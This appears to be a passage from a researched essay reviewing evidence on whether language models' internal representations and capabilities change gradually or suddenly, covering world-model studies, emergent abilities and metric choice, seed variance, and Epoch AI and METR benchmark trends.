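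They tested what this means for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher learned to recognize 33 classes of bird and an attribute of each image, such as the color of the crest. Some students minimized the KL divergence from the teacher, an objective closely related to that of ordinary pretraining. They classified the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but a linear classifier could recover the attribute from their activations only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. Students that matched the teacher's logits classified the birds a little less accurately but kept much more of the attribute information.

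These theorems cover only the last layer, and they show that mismatched pairs exist, not how often training produces them. Some evidence suggests that training produces them less often in larger networks. In the 2025 paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more similar in both their predictions and their representations.

### Orbits and taxi routes

Models whose representations differ geometrically may still use the same concepts, but their concepts can also differ, as they do in two accounts of planetary motion. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the same orbits from forces that depend on mass and distance. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but a goal stated in terms of forces has no direct equivalent in Kepler's account.

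In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict simulated orbits. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should be easy for a model that already represents masses and distances, but its force predictions were poor. A search for the formula that best described them returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The formulas were nonsense, such as a force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

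The team found something similar in the board game Othello. When they trained models of the game to reconstruct the board, the models often produced a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. A model can predict legal moves from a coarser description than the full board.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit result to the experiment's setup. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the model had to learn which tokens stood for nearby positions, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates. Networks that received 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). Networks that received only the last two positions encoded the forces almost perfectly and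 the ellipse less well. The same architecture can therefore learn mainly Kepler's description or mainly Newton's, depending on how much history it receives. Liu and colleagues call this switch a phase transition, but it occurs between separately trained networks, not during training. The two kinds of network also differ in accuracy, with longer histories giving lower errors.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) disputes the test itself. It argues that adapting a model to a new task through further training corrupts the physics the model had encoded, and it recommends linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a quantity from a model's activations. If this is right, the poor force predictions may partly result from the further training.

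An earlier experiment shows that a model's behavior can mislead researchers about its internal structure. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly all of the turns the models predicted were legal, but the map reconstructed from a model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations and nonexistent flyovers. The models also failed a compression test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination.

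Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the model trained on random walks and found a highly faithful map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations, and when they edited the activations to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn from there. The illegal turns came from overlap between the directions that encode thousands of intersections. On long, unusual rides, the signal for the true position weakened and another intersection's could take over, so the model sometimes lost track of where the taxi was on the map. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on rides with forced detours from 63% to 72%.

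This reanalysis undercuts the claim that the random-walk model had an incoherent map, but it also supplies better evidence that models with the same score can differ inside. Vafa and colleagues had trained another model on shortest routes only, and its predicted turns were just as reliably legal:

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted turns that are legal | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
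| Compression score (1.00 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes when 75% of turns are adversarial detours | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could decode with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |

The legality test did not reveal a large difference between the two models' maps. This is not a clean comparison at equal loss, however, because the models differed in size and training data, and each was tested on its own kind of route.

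### One picture from two networks

The clearest example of identical output comes from much smaller networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its color, so a single picture shows a network's output for every possible input. One of these networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network of the same architecture, starting from random weights, until it drew effectively the same skull.

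In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and the same neurons serve both halves of the face. Changing a single weight can adjust the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves do not become symmetric until the output layer, and changing any weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation because the network splits one concept into disconnected pieces, and pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. The identifiability theorems do not rule this out because they do not constrain the earlier layers.

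The evolved skull got its structure from human visitors who selected symmetric shapes long before anything resembled a face, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent would reach both structures. The evidence for fracture in language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues note that it may have unified its arithmetic or may only have covered more cases.

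### Whether better models converge

A gradualist can answer that these alternatives are mostly theoretical because good models tend to become alike. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world as the models become more capable, even when they differ in architecture and training data, or learn from images instead of text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. If the hypothesis is correct, a highly capable model probably shares most of its structure with other capable models, which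 would make a radical rearrangement less likely.

Later work has questioned how much of the convergence is real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that deeper or wider networks can get higher similarity scores because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with chance scores estimated by random shuffling, the trend towards similar overall geometry largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items closest to each other, but the distances between items did not match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove the global trend when researchers apply it to the highest score across many layers. They regard global convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global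 and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters converge mainly in the layers that process the input, and much less in those that work towards an answer. Training made the models less alike on one common similarity measure, lowering their score from 0.864 to 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found that network size inflates this measure, so the exact figures are hard to interpret. If the pattern holds, though, models differ more in how they reason about a problem than in how they represent the input.

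Agreement on neighbors would also be weak evidence of a shared ontology. Two planets at nearly the same point on nearly the same orbit would be neighbors both in a network that encodes ellipses and in one that encodes forces. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects that even if models converge on the statistics that generate their data, concluding that they represent a single underlying reality requires an independent account of what a representation is about.

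Convergence would constrain the representations a model has at the end of training more than how it reaches them. If weak models differ from one another more than strong ones do, some representations must change as models improve, but the convergence hypothesis doesn't predict how quickly.

### From finished models to the course of training

The comparisons between finished models have a similar limitation. They show that models with different internal structures can have the same loss or benchmark score, which removes one reason to expect every restructuring to disturb the curve. But this doesn't establish that training ever moves a model from one structure to the other, let alone suddenly.

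Training may not often switch a network from one such structure to another. If two structures have exactly the same loss, the loss doesn't push gradient descent toward either, so something else has to drive the change, such as a penalty on large parameters. The loss may also rise along the route between them. In the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 classifiers, moving the trucks from one side of the automobiles to the other would probably mean passing through them, so the network would confuse the two categories on the way and the loss would rise temporarily. In a language model with thousands of dimensions, groups of inputs could more easily move around each other, so this obstacle may be much smaller.

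Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on enough skulls might switch from a fractured to a unified representation, "either gradually or quickly", but they have not run the experiment. Beckmann and colleagues followed one taxi model through training. It learned which turns were legal and the rough direction of the destination before it could locate itself precisely. It seems to have first grouped intersections by the turns they allow and then learned to distinguish the intersections within each group, which is a change in the concepts it used. The researchers' accuracy in decoding the model's position rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, and the model's performance on detours improved at about the same time.

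## Emergent abilities across model sizes and the choice of metric

On some benchmark tasks, every model below a certain size does no better than chance, and then a larger one does well. The smoothness argument depends on scores rising smoothly as models improve, and these tasks are exceptions. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether the jumps reflect something in the models or only the way people score them.

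### Abilities that small models lack

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of emergent abilities from earlier work. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models, because smaller models lack them. On a typical graph, each point is a separately trained model, and scores stay at chance up to some model size and then climb well above it. Wei and colleagues described this as a phase transition.

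Many of the examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" use few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved problems in its input and then solves a new one without further training. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than chance, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

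The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence, shows how hard these jumps were to foresee. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without those major changes.

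The size at which an ability appears also depends on the model family. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice as large did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

Wei and colleagues also anticipated the main objection, that when a scorer accepts only a perfect answer, steady progress on parts of the answer doesn't raise the score. They considered this an incomplete explanation, since many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. But they measured the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers to six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance.

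### Why exact-match scores jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a quantitative theory. Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

ℓ(N) = (c/N)^α

where c and α are positive constants. The model then gives the correct token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly with N. If the answer is K tokens long, the scorer requires all of them to be right, and errors on different tokens are independent, then

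exact-match accuracy ≈ p^K = e^(−Kℓ)

A more lenient metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Ignoring additions and deletions, its expected value is K(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two metrics give very different impressions:

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact-match accuracy |
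|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.02 percentage points to exact-match accuracy, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.96 adds more than six.

A small test set makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with p = 0.5 answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero, which would look like no ability at all.

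Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the independence assumption is false. In arithmetic, for example, one missed carry can make several digits wrong. In their appendix, they call one step of the derivation an approximation "that would make most mathematicians cry". They used the formula to explain the general shape of the published curves, not to fit them exactly.

Exact match makes improvement look more sudden, but the formula limits how much of a jump in accuracy it can explain. For accuracy to rise from 1% to 50%, Kℓ must fall from 4.6 to 0.69, so the loss per token on the task must fall 6.6-fold, however long the answer is. A longer answer moves the rise to larger models but doesn't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis of model size. If α were 0.083, as for the aggregate loss in Michaud's study, the rise would take a model about eight billion times larger. For a tenfold increase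 in size to be enough, α would have to be about 0.82. So if accuracy really leaps between neighbouring model sizes, and these assumptions roughly hold, the loss on that task must be falling much faster than the aggregate loss, and exact match doesn't explain why.

### Rescoring the same answers

To test their theory, Schaeffer and colleagues used four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply at the largest size. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model beat chance. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length.

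The team next surveyed BIG-Bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, the abilities appeared under only four of these metrics, and two of the four accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Those two were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure is weak evidence by itself, since the most widely used metrics might account for most cases anyway. But BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to the same task, and the jumps generally did not appear under the others, which is stronger evidence.

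The team also rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped. When they used the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the actual outcome, the jumps disappeared.

Multiple-choice grading turns small changes into large ones for a different reason than exact match. If a model's probability for the correct option rises from 24% to 26% while the strongest wrong option stays at 25%, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying score grows as a·log s + b, where s is the scale of the model, and success appears suddenly when the score crosses a threshold. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so the average jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

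Finally, the researchers deliberately made abilities seem to emerge suddenly by changing the metric, even though the underlying performance improved smoothly. They chose image models because they knew of no reports of abrupt changes there. They first tested autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks grew, their reconstruction error fell smoothly, but when the researchers scored them by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but their scores jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a sequence right.

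### What the metric argument shows about internals

Schaeffer and colleagues defined emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable changes in a model's outputs, and they asked what happens when researchers score a fixed set of outputs differently. They cautioned that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview for *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. He said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

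Even this stronger claim is about whether abilities can be predicted, not how they arise inside a model. Switching from exact match to edit distance does not change the model. The derivation starts from a smoothly falling loss per token, but many small, abrupt changes inside the model can add up to a smooth loss. The metric argument therefore removes one reason to believe in sudden internal change but gives no reason to believe in gradual change. A jump in exact-match accuracy is likely whether or not anything reorganized inside the model, so by itself it is poor evidence either way.

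In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepted much of the metric argument but denied that all emergence is a mirage. He compared a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump grows steadily with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, in that one wrong step can send a long chain of reasoning completely off track. An all-or-nothing score may therefore describe the model's usefulness better than one that gives partial credit.

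In such cases, the metric is discontinuous because the task itself is. Barak added that before people have solved a hard task, they often don't know how to divide it into simpler, predictable parts. So developers could predict a larger model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

Barak's point counts against the claim that smooth curves make abilities predictable. But it isn't evidence of restructuring, because the athlete can become able to clear the hurdle without any internal reorganization. Barak also cited one of his own experiments, in which a network's error fell abruptly while the weights on the relevant inputs grew more gradually.

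### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps remain under a continuous metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss instead of model size.

Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve of score against loss. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start, with rank correlations between loss and score of about −0.95 or stronger. This is good evidence for the gradualist view that aggregate loss tracks what a model can do, at least when the data and architecture stay the same.

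The other four benchmarks were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the GSM8K collection of arithmetic word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, by contrast, models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. On MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also measured the probability of the correct answer and found the same threshold.

The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argued that this was not progress on the task. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so only a score below 0.75 shows knowledge. Du and colleagues suspected the smooth LaMDA curves in Schaeffer's paper had the same problem. By their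 reckoning, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown.

Performance stops being flat and begins to climb at a loss of 2.2, but it doesn't jump there. The figure depends on the text and tokenization used in this study, so it can't be applied directly to other models. The result is still evidence against relying on the loss curve to warn of such changes, because the loss fell steadily on both sides of the threshold, and scores at losses above 2.2 did not indicate that an improvement was coming. Du and colleagues attributed the difference between the two groups of benchmarks to difficulty and did not examine the models' internals.

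### Learning to give the right kind of answer

A continuous metric can also exaggerate how smoothly an ability grows. Suppose a small model usually continues a multiple-choice question with ordinary prose and gives each of the letters A to D a probability of 0.1%. A larger model has learned to answer with one of these letters and gives each of them 25%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 nats to 1.4, even though the larger model is no better at distinguishing the correct answer from the others.

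This matters for the curves that Perez and Nanda used to argue that dangerous behaviour might be foreseeable. The log-probability of the correct answer may rise smoothly in part because models are learning what kind of answer to give. The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could develop separately and more suddenly. Du and colleagues made a similar objection to an earlier study, in which right and wrong answers both became more probable during training and their probabilities diverged only near the end.

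Schaeffer and a larger team later found a related reason why downstream scores, meaning scores on particular tasks after pretraining, are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They began with the log-probability of the correct answer and followed each step in its conversion to accuracy:

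log p(correct) → p(correct) → p(correct) / Σ p(available options) → right or wrong

At each stage, they measured how closely the score on a single question tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log-probability. When they divided the probability by the total probability of the available options, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for only about 40% of questions. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

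Most of the loss of predictability came from the probabilities models assign to the incorrect options. A model that gives the correct option 40% answers correctly if the remaining 60% is spread evenly over three other options, but incorrectly if it all goes to one of them. As models grow, probability shifts among the incorrect options in ways that are hard to predict, and these shifts don't average out over a benchmark.

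Using the Brier score did not make performance predictable again. This qualifies the 2023 paper, which had used the same score to show that LaMDA's improvement was smooth and predictable. A curve without jumps can still be hard to extrapolate. The unpredictability isn't evidence of a sudden change inside the model, since it can come from many small shifts in probability.

### Opposite trends that cancel

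Behaviour can also change greatly while a benchmark average stays flat. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, evaluated 56 models and sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. They measured performance with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability assigned to the available options.

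Below the model size at which MMLU scores start to rise steeply, performance on the easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions. As models grew, they got worse and then better at the hard questions, while on the easy questions they got better, then worse, then better again. The two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on the easy questions recovered and both groups improved together. The pattern appeared to varying degrees on six benchmarks. On Persian question-answering, the continuous metric smoothed out the jump in the overall score, but on MMLU and arithmetic a sharp rise remained.

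One of the hardest MMLU questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to flow from hot to cold without external energy, which would be right if the question had no negation, and only 18% to the correct answer, flow from cold to hot without external energy. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the "doesn't" will do worse than that. A still larger model can take the negation into account and answer correctly.

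Wu and Lo used the separate trends to forecast the jump. They fitted curves to the easy and hard questions using only models from before the jump, averaged the two curves and converted the average into accuracy. On three benchmarks this worked better than fitting a single S-curve to the accuracy. But they had located the threshold by eye and chosen the type of curve to suit the shapes they had already seen, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

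Wu and Lo's study is a real example of changes cancelling out in a benchmark score, which could also happen in a loss curve. Among the smaller models, answers changed with model size even though the benchmark showed no progress. That change could still have been gradual, and the data come only from the models' answers, not their internals.

### When training runs split into two groups

Most scaling graphs show one model at each size, so if models of the same size vary a lot, a jump between two points may be partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues tested this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) by training many copies of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

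Researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. More runs succeeded at larger sizes.

A share of successes that grows gradually produces a smooth average, even if each run either succeeds or fails. If a fraction q of runs succeeds with accuracy a and the rest fail with accuracy b, the mean is

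mean accuracy = q·a + (1 − q)·b

If a share q of training runs score a = 95% and the rest score b = 5%, the mean score rises smoothly from 14% to 86% as q rises from 10% to 90%, although no run scores near 50%. The most common score jumps from 5% to 95% when q passes 50%. Someone who trains one model per size will probably see a jump too, but the size at which it occurs will depend on the random seeds.

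The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the grouping was not a product of exact-match scoring. The split appeared suddenly between two layers, where every model failed, and three, where some succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for learning the task. The number of layers must be a whole number, so there is no intermediate size at which to look for a more gradual change.

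The researchers also experimented with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training large models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each copy, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher.

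The loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, but the distribution of ordinary pretraining loss had a single, nearly symmetric peak. A researcher who saw only the pretraining loss would have had no reason to suspect two kinds of model. However, the ability in question was mainly the ability to use an answer format.

Another experiment tested something closer to a difference in concepts. Models learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order, and test sentences showed which rule a model had learned. With three layers, most models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most followed the grammatical rule and scored 100%, while some followed the word-order rule and scored 0%.

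When the researchers raised the share of sentences that favored the grammatical rule to 10% of the training data, mean accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%. An average can therefore change abruptly even under Zhao and colleagues' explanation of emergence as a gradual shift in probabilities.

### From one model to another

Comparisons across model sizes have another limitation as evidence about restructuring. Developers trained each GPT-3 model from its own starting weights, so the largest model is not a later stage of a smaller one, and no concept passed from one to the other. An ontological crisis happens within a single agent, so a jump between two separately trained models shows only that they ended up different.

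Each model might have developed its abilities slowly. Conversely, suppose every model acquires an ability in a single training step, at a random time that tends to be earlier in larger models. The share of models with the ability by the end of training would still rise smoothly with size.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found much the same pattern in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs at each size, with 154 checkpoints per run. One task was to complete a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and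 the next.

The team then looked for the internal change responsible. Attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, had gone from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the relevant tokens. The researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump on the checkpoint just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is strong evidence that the change in attention caused the improvement.

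Early progress may have been too small to see, as on the plateaus of deep linear networks. A rise in probability from one in a million to one in a thousand would be invisible on an ordinary graph. The main tests also used a single prompt per task, and later checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took hundreds of steps could still have looked like one jump.

In further experiments on artificial data, Baherwani and colleagues found that how abruptly the loss fell depended on how hard the right attention pattern was to find. When a model had to pick out a few relevant cells from a longer sequence, its loss curve changed from smooth to a long plateau followed by a drop. When they biased the model's attention towards the right cells, the plateau almost vanished.

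*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Baherwani and colleagues partly answer this question for a few simple tasks in small Pythia models. They traced the jumps to a change in where the model looks for information, which need not involve a new concept of what the information is about. They have not tested more sophisticated abilities or models with more than a billion parameters.

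## Benchmark trends across successive released models

Public arguments about smooth progress usually rely on graphs of trends over calendar time, in which each point is a released model. Many of these graphs use one of two measures. The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single capability score. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures the length of tasks that a model can complete.

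### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. Epoch gets around this with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, partly as a way to detect rapid accelerations. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that

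expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) are about equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 points on WeirdML.

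The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point also depends on modelling assumptions. The straightness of a trend therefore depends partly on the scale, since stretching the upper part would make the trend accelerate without changing the order of the models.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on Epoch AI's scale when it was released on November 9, 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The trend fitted to models released by June 2026 predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November, with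 a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues called its score "just one data point", and Epoch had just changed its scoring method, which moved most scores by about a point.

### How METR measures task length

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and records how long they take. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting an S-curve to each model's results, which can be written as

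P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, β sets the steepness, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time. The AI itself is typically several times faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019. For models since 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days from METR's corrected data (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days). That is roughly sevenfold growth a year (fivefold to elevenfold across the interval).

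Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its statistical model. Fixing the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The estimates are weakest for the most capable models, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the task collection nearly saturated. METR warned in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

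Earlier measurements had a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR then had only 14 tasks in that range. Some successes on long tasks are also spurious. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally counted as successes.

Agreement between the two measures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the components.

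### Breaks in the trends

Benchmark scores have not risen quite smoothly across released models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each predicted later models. The measures were the ECI, METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On all but the WeirdML index, two separate straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On Epoch's more recent ECI fits, the two lines were nearly five points apart when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

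The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models tested on it get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. The other measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. Developers have concentrated training on such tasks, so the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

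It is difficult to date a break in a trend. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put a 90% acceleration of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration of METR's time horizons in October 2024. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own version of the index when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The recent trend was between 1.86 and 4.28 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which model marked the break. A single release is even harder to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend at the 50% success level, but on it or slightly below at the 80% level.

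The 2024 break in benchmark trends is poor evidence of restructuring. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and models began using more computing power to answer each question and writing out their reasoning. Writing out reasoning could raise scores without changing a model's concepts, just as scratch paper helps students solve harder sums using the concepts they already have.

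### Why the trends look smooth

Averaging over tasks can hide a reorganization that improves only a few of a model's abilities, as it can in aggregate loss, but not one that improves most of them at once. Suppose the index draws on 20 equally informative benchmarks with a slope of 0.14, and a model scores about 50% on each. If a reorganization raised its score on one benchmark from 20% to 80% and left the rest unchanged, its ECI would rise by about one point, less than a month of progress at the current rate. The same improvement on all 20 would add about 20 points.

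GPT-6 Astra may be a real example. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, measured by the time the task takes humans. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all of their tasks. Yet its initial ECI score of 166 was close to the trend for autumn 2026. Work without written reasoning depends on what the network computes internally, so the no-CoT result bears on the worry about sudden restructuring more directly than most benchmarks do. But it doesn't show whether Astra has different concepts or simply carries out more steps with the same ones.

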